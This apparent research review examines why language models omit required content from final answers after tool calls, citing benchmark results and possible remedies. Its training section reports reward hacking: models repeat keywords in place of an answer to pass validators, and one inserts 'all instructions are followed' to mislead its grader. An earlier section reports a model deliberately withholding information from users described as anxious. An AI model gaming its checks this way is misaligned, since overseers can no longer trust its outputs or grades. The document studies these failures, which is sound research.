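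Harada and colleagues gave ten models 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well, and added one to ten instructions to each. The instructions covered keywords, bullet points, length, capital letters and punctuation. The researchers combined only instructions that didn't conflict, and used code to check whether the models followed each one.

Suppose a model follows each instruction with probability p, and failing one makes it neither more nor less likely to fail another. The probability that it follows all n instructions is then:

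P(all n) = p × p × … × p = p^n

With seven instructions, a model that follows each one 98% of the time follows all of them 87% of the time (0.98^7 ≈ 0.87). If it follows each one 90% of the time, the result is only 48% (0.90^7 ≈ 0.48). This table applies the formula to GPT-4o's measured averages:

| Instructions | Measured rate per instruction | Predicted all-met rate if p stayed at 0.94 | Predicted all-met rate from the measured p | Measured all-met rate |
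|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The formula works well with rates measured under load, but greatly overestimates success with the rate for a single instruction. Harada and colleagues found the same across six models. With ten instructions, multiplying the success rates measured in isolation missed the true rate of meeting all ten by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.02 for rates measured alongside nine other instructions.

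Adding instructions gives the model more chances to fail, which makes a complete answer less likely but doesn't make any particular omission more likely. It also makes each instruction harder to follow, and only this second effect could explain why a model that can easily write REF-204 leaves it out.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested omissions more directly in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 given words. Given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. With few words, many models left a word out about as often as they used a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". As the list grew, omissions became the more common error. With 500 words, Llama 4 Scout omitted a word about 35 times as often as it changed one.

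Conflict between instructions may add to the problem. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that tension between instructions is an important reason why performance falls as the number of instructions rises. In a tool task, for example, a length limit may leave little room for the required facts. But conflict can't be the whole explanation, because performance also fell in Harada and colleagues' tests, which excluded conflicting instructions.

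Models include required words unusually reliably even as constraints are added, which is a serious objection to blaming the number of requirements. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports results for 15 models with up to 12 constraints. The models included the mandatory words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 80% of the time on average across all the tests. For an exact number of paragraphs, the same figures were 100% and 40%. In Harada and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's weakest results on single instructions were also for counting. It produced the right number of a particular character 62% of the time and the right number of sentences 73% of the time. Much of the fall in the rate at which models meet every requirement therefore comes from miscounting rather than missing content.

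Newer models can also handle far longer lists of required words. Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring software, repeated the business-report test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750.

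*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules. With ten rules, the models met all of them in 59% to 94% of responses, and with 80 rules they almost never did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arize's results, because Eliav measured the share of perfect responses and Arize measured the share of words included. A model that followed each of 80 independent rules 99% of the time would produce a perfect response only 45% of the time (0.99^80). Eliav's rules also included a word count, a paragraph count and a fixed closing sentence.

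A final answer in CCTU is subject to at most three kinds of constraint. If recent models can include hundreds of words from a list, the number of requirements is unlikely to be the main reason for a missing keyword. Mixing different kinds of requirement may matter more. The 80% average for mandatory words comes from prompts that combined them with different demands, such as avoiding a letter, whereas Arize's prompts required only that the report include certain words and be coherent.

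### Distance and competing text

In the wattage example, the model reads the rule about REF-204 first, then the question, then its own tool calls and two product records. The rule may have less influence on the answer because it is far from the answer or because other material competes with it.

Models tend to follow long instructions less well. Qi and colleagues found that models completely followed almost none of the instructions longer than 6,000 words. But long instructions usually contain more constraints too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length.

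Long conversations provide better evidence, and *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises two tests that used them. In MMMT-IF, models answered questions about images over up to 20 turns while requirements on the form of the answer accumulated. Average compliance fell from 81% on the first turn to 64% on the twentieth, although the growing number of requirements could explain part of the drop. In SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations, compliance fell by more than 11% with only one requirement and by more than 38% with several at once. Distance therefore seems to have a modest effect of its own.

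Mittal (2026), also covered in Kutomanov's review, tested conditions closer to the competing demands of a tool task. The study combined requirements on the form of an answer with a second task, such as solving a chain of arithmetic problems or retelling a long text. Compliance with the form requirements fell by 2% to 21%. It hardly fell for prohibitions, but fell by up to 50% for requirements that apply at the end of an answer. The rule that the Liberty Bell answer must end with a period is a requirement of this last kind.

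Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured a larger drop, but their result is less relevant to tool use. They tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. When a model received the whole task at once, average performance was 90%. When a simulated user revealed the same information one piece at a time, it fell to 65%. In one problem, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. The simulated user first asks only when he'll be ready, and later adds how many he makes per hour and how many melt. Models tended to guess the missing details, propose a solution too early and then rely on it.

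Distance can't explain that result, because performance fell even in two-turn conversations. A tool task also states its requirements at the start, so the model doesn't have to guess them. Later researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92% to 100% of their performance on complete instructions, which suggests that most of the drop comes from behaviour that training can change.

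Length alone also looks like a weak explanation for lost content at the scale of CCTU, whose prompts average under 5,000 tokens, not counting tool outputs. Eliav hid facts about invented places, guilds and creatures in texts of up to 512,000 tokens. All five models found 98% to 100% of the facts in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, and they missed many only at 128,000 tokens and above.

However, Eliav's questions specified which fact the model had to find. The wattage task doesn't end with a request for a reference code, so the model has to apply the rule without a cue. A model could answer "What is the reference code?" correctly every time and still leave the code out of its answer to the wattage task.

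The same distinction limits what we can conclude from a result in sessions with tool calls. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule whose full text was still in the context, and one of them, GLM-5.1, still obeyed after 5,900 tokens of other material. But the ban applies directly to a later request to email an outsider. Such restrictions also resemble the prohibitions that were hardly affected in Mittal's tests.

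The position of the rules affects compliance, but the effect varies by model. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, compliance rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku, fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash, and didn't clearly change for Claude Sonnet 5. Keeping requirements in the system prompt, as CCTU mostly does, therefore doesn't put every model at a disadvantage.

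### Tool outputs that are hard to read

A model may omit a value because it can't find the value in the tool output or work it out. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models on complex JSON responses from tools. Even the strongest models had difficulty processing these responses. The choice of method changed performance by 3% to 50%, and the best method depended on the type and size of the output and on how much reasoning the question needed.

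Suppose the product record for the range listed a wattage for each burner, one for the oven and a "connected load" for the whole appliance at two voltages. A model might leave the range out because it can't determine which number to report. It might also report the wrong number, which would be an inaccuracy rather than an omission. Kate and colleagues' results are about processing in general, so they can't show how often difficult outputs lead to missing content.

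Results on Eliav's long texts suggest what models do when they can't find a fact. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered only two thirds of the questions correctly when the text was in Markdown. In three quarters of the failures, it replied that it had insufficient information, although the text contained the answer. In a tool task, that reply would be a response-content error because the required value was in the model's context, but the user would at least know that something was missing.

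Difficult tool outputs can't explain why REF-204 is missing, because no tool returns it. They also can't explain why the original wattage answer omits two figures. The model wrote that the appliances draw 14,700 W together, and it could hardly have calculated that total without reading both figures. The same reasoning applies to any answer that gives a correct result but omits the values behind it.

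### A habit of brief answers

The CCTU paper attributes content errors to models losing required elements when they summarise. This explains an omission only if the model treats the answer to the main question as sufficient and the other required elements as optional.

Reports written after tool use fail mainly by leaving things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares what programming agents did with what their reports conveyed. Omissions made up 71% of the gap, with each missing or misleading fact weighted. The share rises to 80% if facts that were both left out of the report and misunderstood by a reader are counted as omissions. These figures are shares of what was wrong with the reports, so they don't measure how often reports are incomplete. The missing facts also weren't necessarily ones anyone had asked for.

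In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether a preference for brevity causes omissions, using 100 everyday questions that each had two or three critical items a good answer should contain. In one, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. The answer should warn against running it in the garage because of carbon monoxide, and tell the user to keep it away from doors and windows.

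Each model answered every question twice with only basic facts about the user, and twice with an added note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". An item counted as missing only if two model judges agreed that it was.

| Model | Answers missing a critical item, no preference | With the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
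| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Most of the effect came from shorter answers. The preference cut Gemini's median answer from 482 words to 38. Cahyono also compared answers across several kinds of note, including some that described the user as anxious. Answers with such notes missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than answers without them, but only 3 points more often when the answers were the same length. At equal length, the difference was larger for Gemini (10 points) and DeepSeek (6 points).

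Some omissions seem to be deliberate. When a note described the user as anxious, with or without a preference for brevity, DeepSeek's reasoning included a decision to leave out specific information in 61% to 78% of cases, compared with 1% when the note was neutral. GPT-6 Luna almost never made such a decision. These figures are approximate because they come from another model's reading of the reasoning.

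This is good evidence that pressure to be brief makes models leave out important content, but it doesn't show that models are too brief by default. Without the preference, Gemini wrote hundreds of words and usually included the critical items. The user also hadn't asked for those items, whereas the rule in the wattage example explicitly requires REF-204, and that might be enough to keep it in the summary.

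Models don't have to leave out required content to be brief, either. Under the same preference, one of Gemini's answers about the generator had only 23 words but still included the instruction to keep it at least 20 feet from the house, garage and windows. The complete wattage answer has 17 words, including the one-word reference code. Omitting the code shortens the answer by only that word, so a model that omits it to be brief must have treated it as unimportant.

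Brief answers could still explain some of CCTU's content errors, because at least one of its system prompts tells the model to answer directly. It is less clear where a habit of brevity would come from. One possible source is a training reward like FTRL's, which gives partial credit even if the final message lacks the expected answer. Such a reward could teach a model to put less weight on the final message than on the lookups, but there is no evidence that the companies behind the tested models used similar rewards.

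### Reasoning that draws attention away from the rules

Most recent models can reason before they answer, but *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning can make them worse at following instructions. When told to think step by step, 13 of 14 models scored lower on the IFEval benchmark. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%.

The researchers read the cases in which reasoning changed the result. In one common pattern, the model focused on planning the content and neglected simple rules, such as a word limit. In another, it added a helpful explanation or translation that broke a rule. The first pattern could easily produce an answer that gives the right total but leaves out the reference code.

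They also measured the models' attention to the instructions, meaning the weights that determine how strongly each earlier piece of text affects the next word. While writing the answer, models gave less weight to the constraints if they had reasoned first. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Attention weights add up to 1, so a long passage of reasoning leaves less for everything else, even if the model still uses the instructions effectively.

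The same study contains evidence against applying this to missing keywords. Reasoning often improved compliance with rules about particular words and characters, such as using the letter "q" six times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models tested, barely changed, going from 90.6% to 90.2%.

Harada and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning helps more as the number of requirements grows. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering.

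| Instructions | DeepSeek-V3, all met | DeepSeek-R1, all met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 3 | 85% | 81% |
| 4 | 70% | 74% |
| 7 | 43% | 59% |
| 10 | 19% | 38% |

R1 was slightly worse than V3 with up to three instructions and better with four or more. IFEval prompts have one to three instructions, which may be why Li and colleagues also found R1 slightly behind V3 on that benchmark, at 83.3% to 85.2%. In an example of its reasoning, R1 goes through the instructions one by one and plans how to meet each. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, met all ten instructions 78% of the time at its highest reasoning setting.

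CCTU tasks have about seven constraint types on average, and most models did better on them with thinking enabled. Reasoning may still cause individual omissions when it covers only the lookups and not the rules for the answer. But it has the weakest support as a general explanation, because the evidence comes mostly from old or small models given short lists of rules.

### Loss before the model writes the answer

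In long tasks, context compaction may remove the rule and the tool outputs from the model's context before it writes the answer.

Chen's *Governance Decay* experiments tested this for workplace rules. The models obeyed the rules while they could see them but often broke them after a summary replaced the earlier history, mainly when the summary left the rule out. When Chen put the rule back into an otherwise identical summary, the tested model obeyed it again. The choice of model writing the summary also affected compliance more than the choice of model acting on it, so a model that seems reliable may fail when it works from another model's summary.

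A summary can lose data as well as rules. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) examines systems in which one model delegates parts of a task to others and receives their reports. In one arrangement using Qwen2.5-32B, the system found an important fact in 27 of 100 sessions, then lost it at a hand-off in 22 of those 27. In one task, the system lost a warning sign and therefore failed to screen a company's owner. GPT-4.1 mini lost far fewer facts. A single model working without delegation cannot lose facts this way because it has no hand-offs.

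This is the most direct evidence that summarising removes needed information from a model's findings. However, these summaries passed between models and were not final answers to a user.

Compaction is unlikely to explain the errors in CCTU, because its tasks are short and most of their requirements are in the system prompt. Chen found no loss when a rule was in a system message that the software preserved during compaction. The risk is greater for a requirement that a user types early in a long session, such as "include the serial number in your report", because the software may later condense that message.

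### Separating a lost requirement from lost data

If the wattage is missing from an answer, the model may not have applied the rule asking for it, or it may not have had the figure when it wrote the answer. If REF-204 is missing, the problem must involve the rule, because the code doesn't depend on any tool. An experiment to separate the two explanations could therefore use the wattage example and follow Chen's method of restoring one line to an otherwise unchanged summary.

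The experiment would start from a saved session in which both lookups have succeeded, so that no failed tool call can affect the result. The product records should be long enough for the model to omit something reasonably often. Just before the model writes its final answer, the experimenter inserts one of four texts of equal length:

- unrelated text about kitchen appliances
- the rule, including the code REF-204
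- the two wattages, as the tool returned them
- the rule and the two wattages

A program then checks each of the four required elements separately. The first version shows how often each element goes missing without help. Comparing it with the others gives the following predictions:

| Problem | Effect of adding the rule | Effect of adding the wattages |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't apply the rule | The code and both wattages appear more often | The code is still missing |
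| The model can't find the wattages | The code may appear, but the wattages are still missing | The wattages appear more often |
| Both | Only the code appears more often | Little change, because the model still doesn't apply the rule |
| Neither | Little change | Little change |

Adding the wattages might lead a model to copy them into its answer because it has just read them, even if it isn't applying the rule. To check for this, the experimenter can make two copies of the original session and replace the request for an answer with a different question in each: "What must the final answer contain?" and "What wattage did the tool return for the range?" A model that can answer only the first question has lost the data, and one that can answer only the second has lost the requirement.

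A model might answer both questions correctly and still leave the elements out of its summary. It would then have the information it needed, but either fail to use it without a cue or treat it as unnecessary for the user. Comparing a summary with a report of every returned value, as proposed for CCTU, would help show whether a tendency to be brief causes the omissions.

If omissions are rare, comparing the versions takes more runs. With 200 runs of each version, a fall in the omission rate from 20% to 10% would be about 2.8 times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be chance. If the model omitted the code only 2% of the time, as GPT-4o did with single keywords, 200 runs would produce about four omissions, too few to compare the versions. The runs should also cover many products and rules, because repeating one question 200 times would show only how the model handles that question.

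The same four texts would work after compaction, when a summary of the session has replaced the full history. The experimenter would have to move the rule from the system prompt to an early message that the summary replaces. If the model includes the code only when the inserted text contains the rule, the summary has lost the rule. If it includes the code every time but gives the wattages only when the inserted text contains them, the summary has kept the rule but lost the wattages.

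## What restores the missing content

A remedy can also help test why content was left out. If a model supplies a missing wattage after a reminder that contains no new data, it must already have had the wattage. Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of test on saved sessions of research and business work. They kept everything the agent had done unchanged and varied only how it wrote its reply.

### Stating what the reply must contain

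The test covers 256 points at which an agent was about to reply, 32 for each of eight models. The researchers first took points that followed a context compaction or opened a later session, then drew the rest at random. At each point, the model wrote the reply under six conditions.

| Condition | What the model received | Failed replies | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Its working context, with no added instruction | 52% | 1.41 |
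| Notice | The same, plus a note in the system prompt about what the user had seen | 50% | 1.34 |
| Requirements | Its working context, plus a last message listing what the reply must contain | 43% | 1.07 |
| Separate pass | A new conversation with the work record | 47% | 1.37 |
| Fact list | A new conversation with a list of results that the model had extracted from its work | 49% | 1.45 |
| Separate pass with requirements | A new conversation with the work record and the requirements | 42% | 1.16 |

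The notice said that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies. The requirements message repeated this and required the model to answer the latest message first, then say what it had done, what the result was, what came next and where the user could check the evidence. The model also had to define any name the user hadn't seen.

The requirements lowered the failure rate by 9.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 16.8). The notice lowered it by 2.7 points (−5.2 to 11.2), which is not a measurable effect. The two conditions that included the requirements differed by 0.4 points (−6.9 to 7.5), so writing in a new conversation added no measurable benefit to them. The fact list meant the model did not have to work from its long history of tool outputs, but it made no clear difference. This is some evidence against a cluttered context as the cause of the omissions.

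The count of omissions is more relevant here than the failure rate because most failed replies in this study contain names that the user can't interpret. When the models were given the requirements, omissions fell by only about a fifth, from 0.68 to 0.54 per reply, while errors fell from 0.73 to 0.53. Jiang and colleagues give no interval for the omissions alone.

The result supports a remedy for REF-204 only indirectly. The requirements were general ones that the researchers wrote for every reply. None came from the user or named a particular element, and nobody stated them in the default condition. A model in CCTU already has the rule in its system prompt, so a reminder would repeat a specific instruction instead of introducing a general one. The notice was also in the system prompt, whereas the requirements came last. No condition put the full list in the system prompt, so the models may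 have followed it because it was concrete, recent, or both.

The requirements cut Claude Opus 5's failure rate from 72% to 53%, but MiniMax M3's rose from 53% to 59%. With 32 replies per model, that rise is two more failed replies and could easily be due to chance.

### Rewriting a reply and choosing among several

A second model can repair the reply afterwards, which is useful if a programmer can't change the agent's prompt. Jiang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the request, the work record and the default reply, and told it to rewrite the reply under the same requirements, using only facts from the record. The failure rate fell from 52% to 36%. Five people read either the original or the rewrite at 83 of the points, without knowing which, and the share of readers who failed a reply fell from 52% to 32%.

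The rewrite reduced omissions from 0.68 to 0.59 per reply, slightly less than the requirements alone, which reduced them to 0.54. That difference is about 13 omissions over 256 replies, so it may not be meaningful. The result does show that a reply can become much easier to read without becoming much more complete. The rewriting model also needs the work record, because it couldn't restore either appliance's wattage from "The two appliances draw 14,700 W together" alone.

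To separate ability from default behaviour, the researchers had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, write 16 replies at each of 100 points. They counted the share of points at which at least one reply was usable:

| Replies per point | Default | Separate pass with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 81% | 97% |

The model could therefore write a usable reply in nearly every situation, but by default its first attempt usually wasn't usable. Some situations were much harder than others. If every reply had an independent 36% chance of being usable, at least one of four replies would be usable in 83% of situations (1 − 0.64⁴), but the measured figure is 65%.

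Default behaviour explains this better than an inability to process the tool outputs does. The evidence comes from only one model, though, and "usable" again mostly means that the user can interpret the reply. To benefit from several attempts, an application also needs a way to recognise the good one.

### Sending the answer back with an error message

Another remedy is to send a faulty answer back to the model with an error message, as CCTU's checking program does. Ye and colleagues found that after such feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its violations, the other models corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI o3 corrected only 18.57%.

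These rates cover all 12 constraint types, and Ye and colleagues give no separate figure for content. They found that models corrected mistakes in tool parameters relatively often, but they see much room for improvement in corrections to the final answer. If the overall rates applied to content, and a model left something out of 10% of its answers, one round of feedback would reduce that to about 3.5% for Claude and 8.1% for o3.

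Models sometimes fail to make a correction because they reason that it is unnecessary. In one task, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro had to call a tool for finding academic papers together with a second tool. An error message named the tools it could combine. With thinking turned on, the model reasoned that it had already used one of them, called the paper finder alone and got the same error. With thinking turned off, it followed the message and succeeded. Thinking improved the correction rates of only four of the nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

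The method needs a validator, a function that checks whether the answer meets a requirement, for each requirement. CCTU's tasks come with validators, but an ordinary assistant receives new requirements, such as "mention the warranty if it's under two years", that have no validator yet. A company can more easily write one for a rule that applies to every answer.

The wording of the error message affects what a successful correction proves. A model told "Missing: 5,000 W" could complete its answer even if it had lost the tool output. If the message is only "The range's wattage is missing" and the model then writes 5,000 W without another lookup, it must still have had access to the figure.

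### Required fields in an output schema

An *output schema* is a machine-readable description of an answer's fields, such as "cooktop_watts" and "reference_code", and of the type of value each one takes. Some software only describes the schema to the model in the prompt. Other software enforces it while the model writes:

1. The software converts the schema into rules about which token may come next at each point.
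2. The model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary.
3. The software sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. The software picks the next token from those that remain.

If the schema makes four fields mandatory, the model can't close the object until it has written all four. All four will therefore be present unless the answer hits a length limit first, but they may contain nothing useful. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a valid answer in which the recommendations and key findings fields were both empty lists. An empty field still lacks the required content, but a program can easily detect that it's empty.

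A wrong value is harder to detect than a missing one. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the prompt merely described the format or the software enforced it, but only 48.0% were correct with enforcement, compared with 91.5% without it. All 104 incorrect entries under enforcement had the wrong duration. When one user wanted a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model got the date, time, person and topic right but set the duration to 180 minutes.

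Ray also tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid answers from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct ones from 19.7% to 11.0%. One of the three, SmolLM2, became more accurate, so even models this small don't always lose accuracy. All three are far smaller than the models in CCTU, and the results are weak evidence about larger models.

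Models can stop using tools entirely. Li and colleagues tested seven models on business tasks that required a lookup, such as checking whether a company was legitimate, and ran five rounds for each combination of settings.

| Setting | Measure | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | Sessions with a tool call | 100% | 100% |
| Schema only | Valid answers | 80–100% | 100% |
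| Tools and schema | Sessions with a tool call | 0% | 100% |

The missing tool calls were traced to the way SGLang, a program that runs open models, enforces a JSON schema. A JSON object has to start with a brace, but Qwen models start a tool call with a tag in angle brackets. When the schema was enforced, SGLang blocked the first character of that tag, so the model couldn't call a tool even if it gave the tag the highest score. This explains why neither an explicit order to use a tool nor further training on up to 6,000 examples helped. GPT-5.4-mini's results show that a system can allow tool calls and enforce a schema at the same time.

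Without a lookup, the models still had to fill in the fields. GPT-OSS-20B mostly left them empty, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" in a field about a buyer's background. These aren't response-content errors, because the data never reached the model. A programmer who adds a schema to prevent omissions could therefore get a worse failure instead.

Li and colleagues' solution is to run the model twice. It can call tools in the first pass, without a schema, and then gets the tool outputs and the schema in a second pass without tools. With this method, which requires an extra model call, every session included tool calls and ended in a valid object. These results don't show whether the fields were correct. Ray also recommends having the model solve the problem first and fit the result to a schema afterwards.

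### Training with validators as the reward

A company that trains models can try to change the default itself. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the paper that introduced IFBench, describes how to use validators for this. The researchers took ordinary requests and added up to six constraints to each. The model wrote several responses to the same prompt, validators scored them, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring responses more likely. In its simplest form, the reward for a response y is the share of the n constraints that it satisfies:

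r(y) = (1/n) Σ v(i, y)

Here v(i, y) is 1 if validator i accepts the response and 0 otherwise. The reward has the same form as coverage, so it is higher for a response with three of four required keywords than for a response with only two.

This training worked well for literal elements. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's accuracy from 79.3% to 95.4% on IFEval's keyword instructions and from 25.5% to 44.6% on the new constraints in IFBench. The training may partly draw on ability that models already have. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two older models satisfied over 20% more IFEval prompts with 64 attempts than with one.

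The model also learned to satisfy validators without answering the question. One test prompt is about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit. The response must also use the word "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords, including "shoulder", contain at least 972 words and highlight some text. The output that Pyatkin and colleagues print is only the five keywords in bold, repeated over and over, which passes a keyword check but contains no price.

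*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in five model setups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A model judge rated how well each response answered the underlying request.

| Training | Constraints satisfied (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Validator reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
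| Validator reward with a quality safeguard (CALIF) | 34.64 | 4.59 |

In the smallest model, the validator reward also cut the average response from 485 tokens to 152. A model trained this way might include REF-204 more reliably and the wattages less reliably, because the validators reward only the elements they check. Large models can show the same imbalance. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request received a quality score of 9.33. When Yoon and colleagues required the response to contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which the validator accepted and the judges scored 2.00.

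The safeguard in CALIF measures how probable a response is, per token, under the original model when the prompt contains the request without its constraints. A string of unrelated keywords gets a low value. The method sets two limits from responses that the original model wrote before training, L0 with the constraints in the prompt and L1 without them. If L is the value for a new response, the reward is:

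- r(y), if L is below L0
- r(y) + 0.1, if L is between L0 and L1 and the response satisfies at least one constraint
- 0, if L is above L1

The upper limit is necessary because repeated phrases are highly predictable. When the researchers simply rewarded high probability in the smallest model, responses grew to 1,677 tokens on average and their quality fell to 1.91. CALIF kept quality at its original level but lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

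Other researchers add a direct check of the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues combined the validators with a model that scores general quality. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) rewards a response only if it passes the validators and a separate judge finds that it fulfils the intent of the request. But models can learn to manipulate judges too. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model inserted lines such as "all instructions are followed" into its responses to mislead the grader. The researchers stopped this by adding two grading criteria to check for such tricks.

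### Checklists for models that use tools

None of these training experiments involved tools, but in *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on conversations with tool calls, using checklists instead of validators. Each checklist item has a yes/no question, a pass condition, a weight and a note of which part of the session it concerns. In one conversation, the payments on a van exceed the user's $500 target. One question about the final reply is whether the assistant proposes a cheaper option and doesn't write the caption for the van. A model judge answers each question, and the weighted answers make up the reward.

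After training on 8,000 conversations, the model scored 8 points higher on τ²-Bench than a version trained only to imitate recorded sessions. It also gained 10 points on BFCL-V4 and 12 on ToolSandbox, two other tool-use benchmarks. All three scores measure the whole task, including the choice of tools and parameters, so the gains don't show how much more complete the final replies became.

A checklist suits informational elements because a model judge can accept different wordings. However, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 derive their checklists from recorded sessions, including the assistant's replies. If a reply left out something the user had requested, the checklist could leave it out too.

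Rewarding the model for individual steps made it improve faster at first, but training later collapsed. Training was more stable with one reward for the whole conversation. The researchers attribute the collapse to random errors by the judge and by the language model that simulated the tools, which have more influence when each step gets its own reward.

### The wattage answer with these remedies

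Suppose the rule about the two wattages, the total and REF-204 applies to every comparison of two appliances. The programmer could combine several remedies without retraining the model:

1. The model makes both lookups with no schema in force.
2. The application adds a last message: "Give the cooktop's wattage, the range's wattage, their total and the code REF-204."
3. The model fills in a schema with four required fields, with all wattages in watts.
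4. A program compares the two wattages with the tool outputs, adds them up and checks the total and the code.
5. If the range's field is empty, the program reports that the range's wattage is missing and allows one more attempt.

The schema prevents a missing field, the comparison detects an empty or incorrect one, and the message makes both problems less likely. If the second attempt also fails, the application can show the user which figure it couldn't provide.

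The programmer could also have ordinary code insert REF-204 and add 9,700 to 5,000, so the model only needs to extract the two wattages. This is more reliable than any reminder, but it works only for elements that someone knows about in advance.

A user who types "give me each wattage as well as the total" into a general assistant gets none of this preparation. The application could still have a model list the requirements in the request and repeat them just before the answer. This adds little overhead, but the model gets no reminder of any requirement missing from the list.
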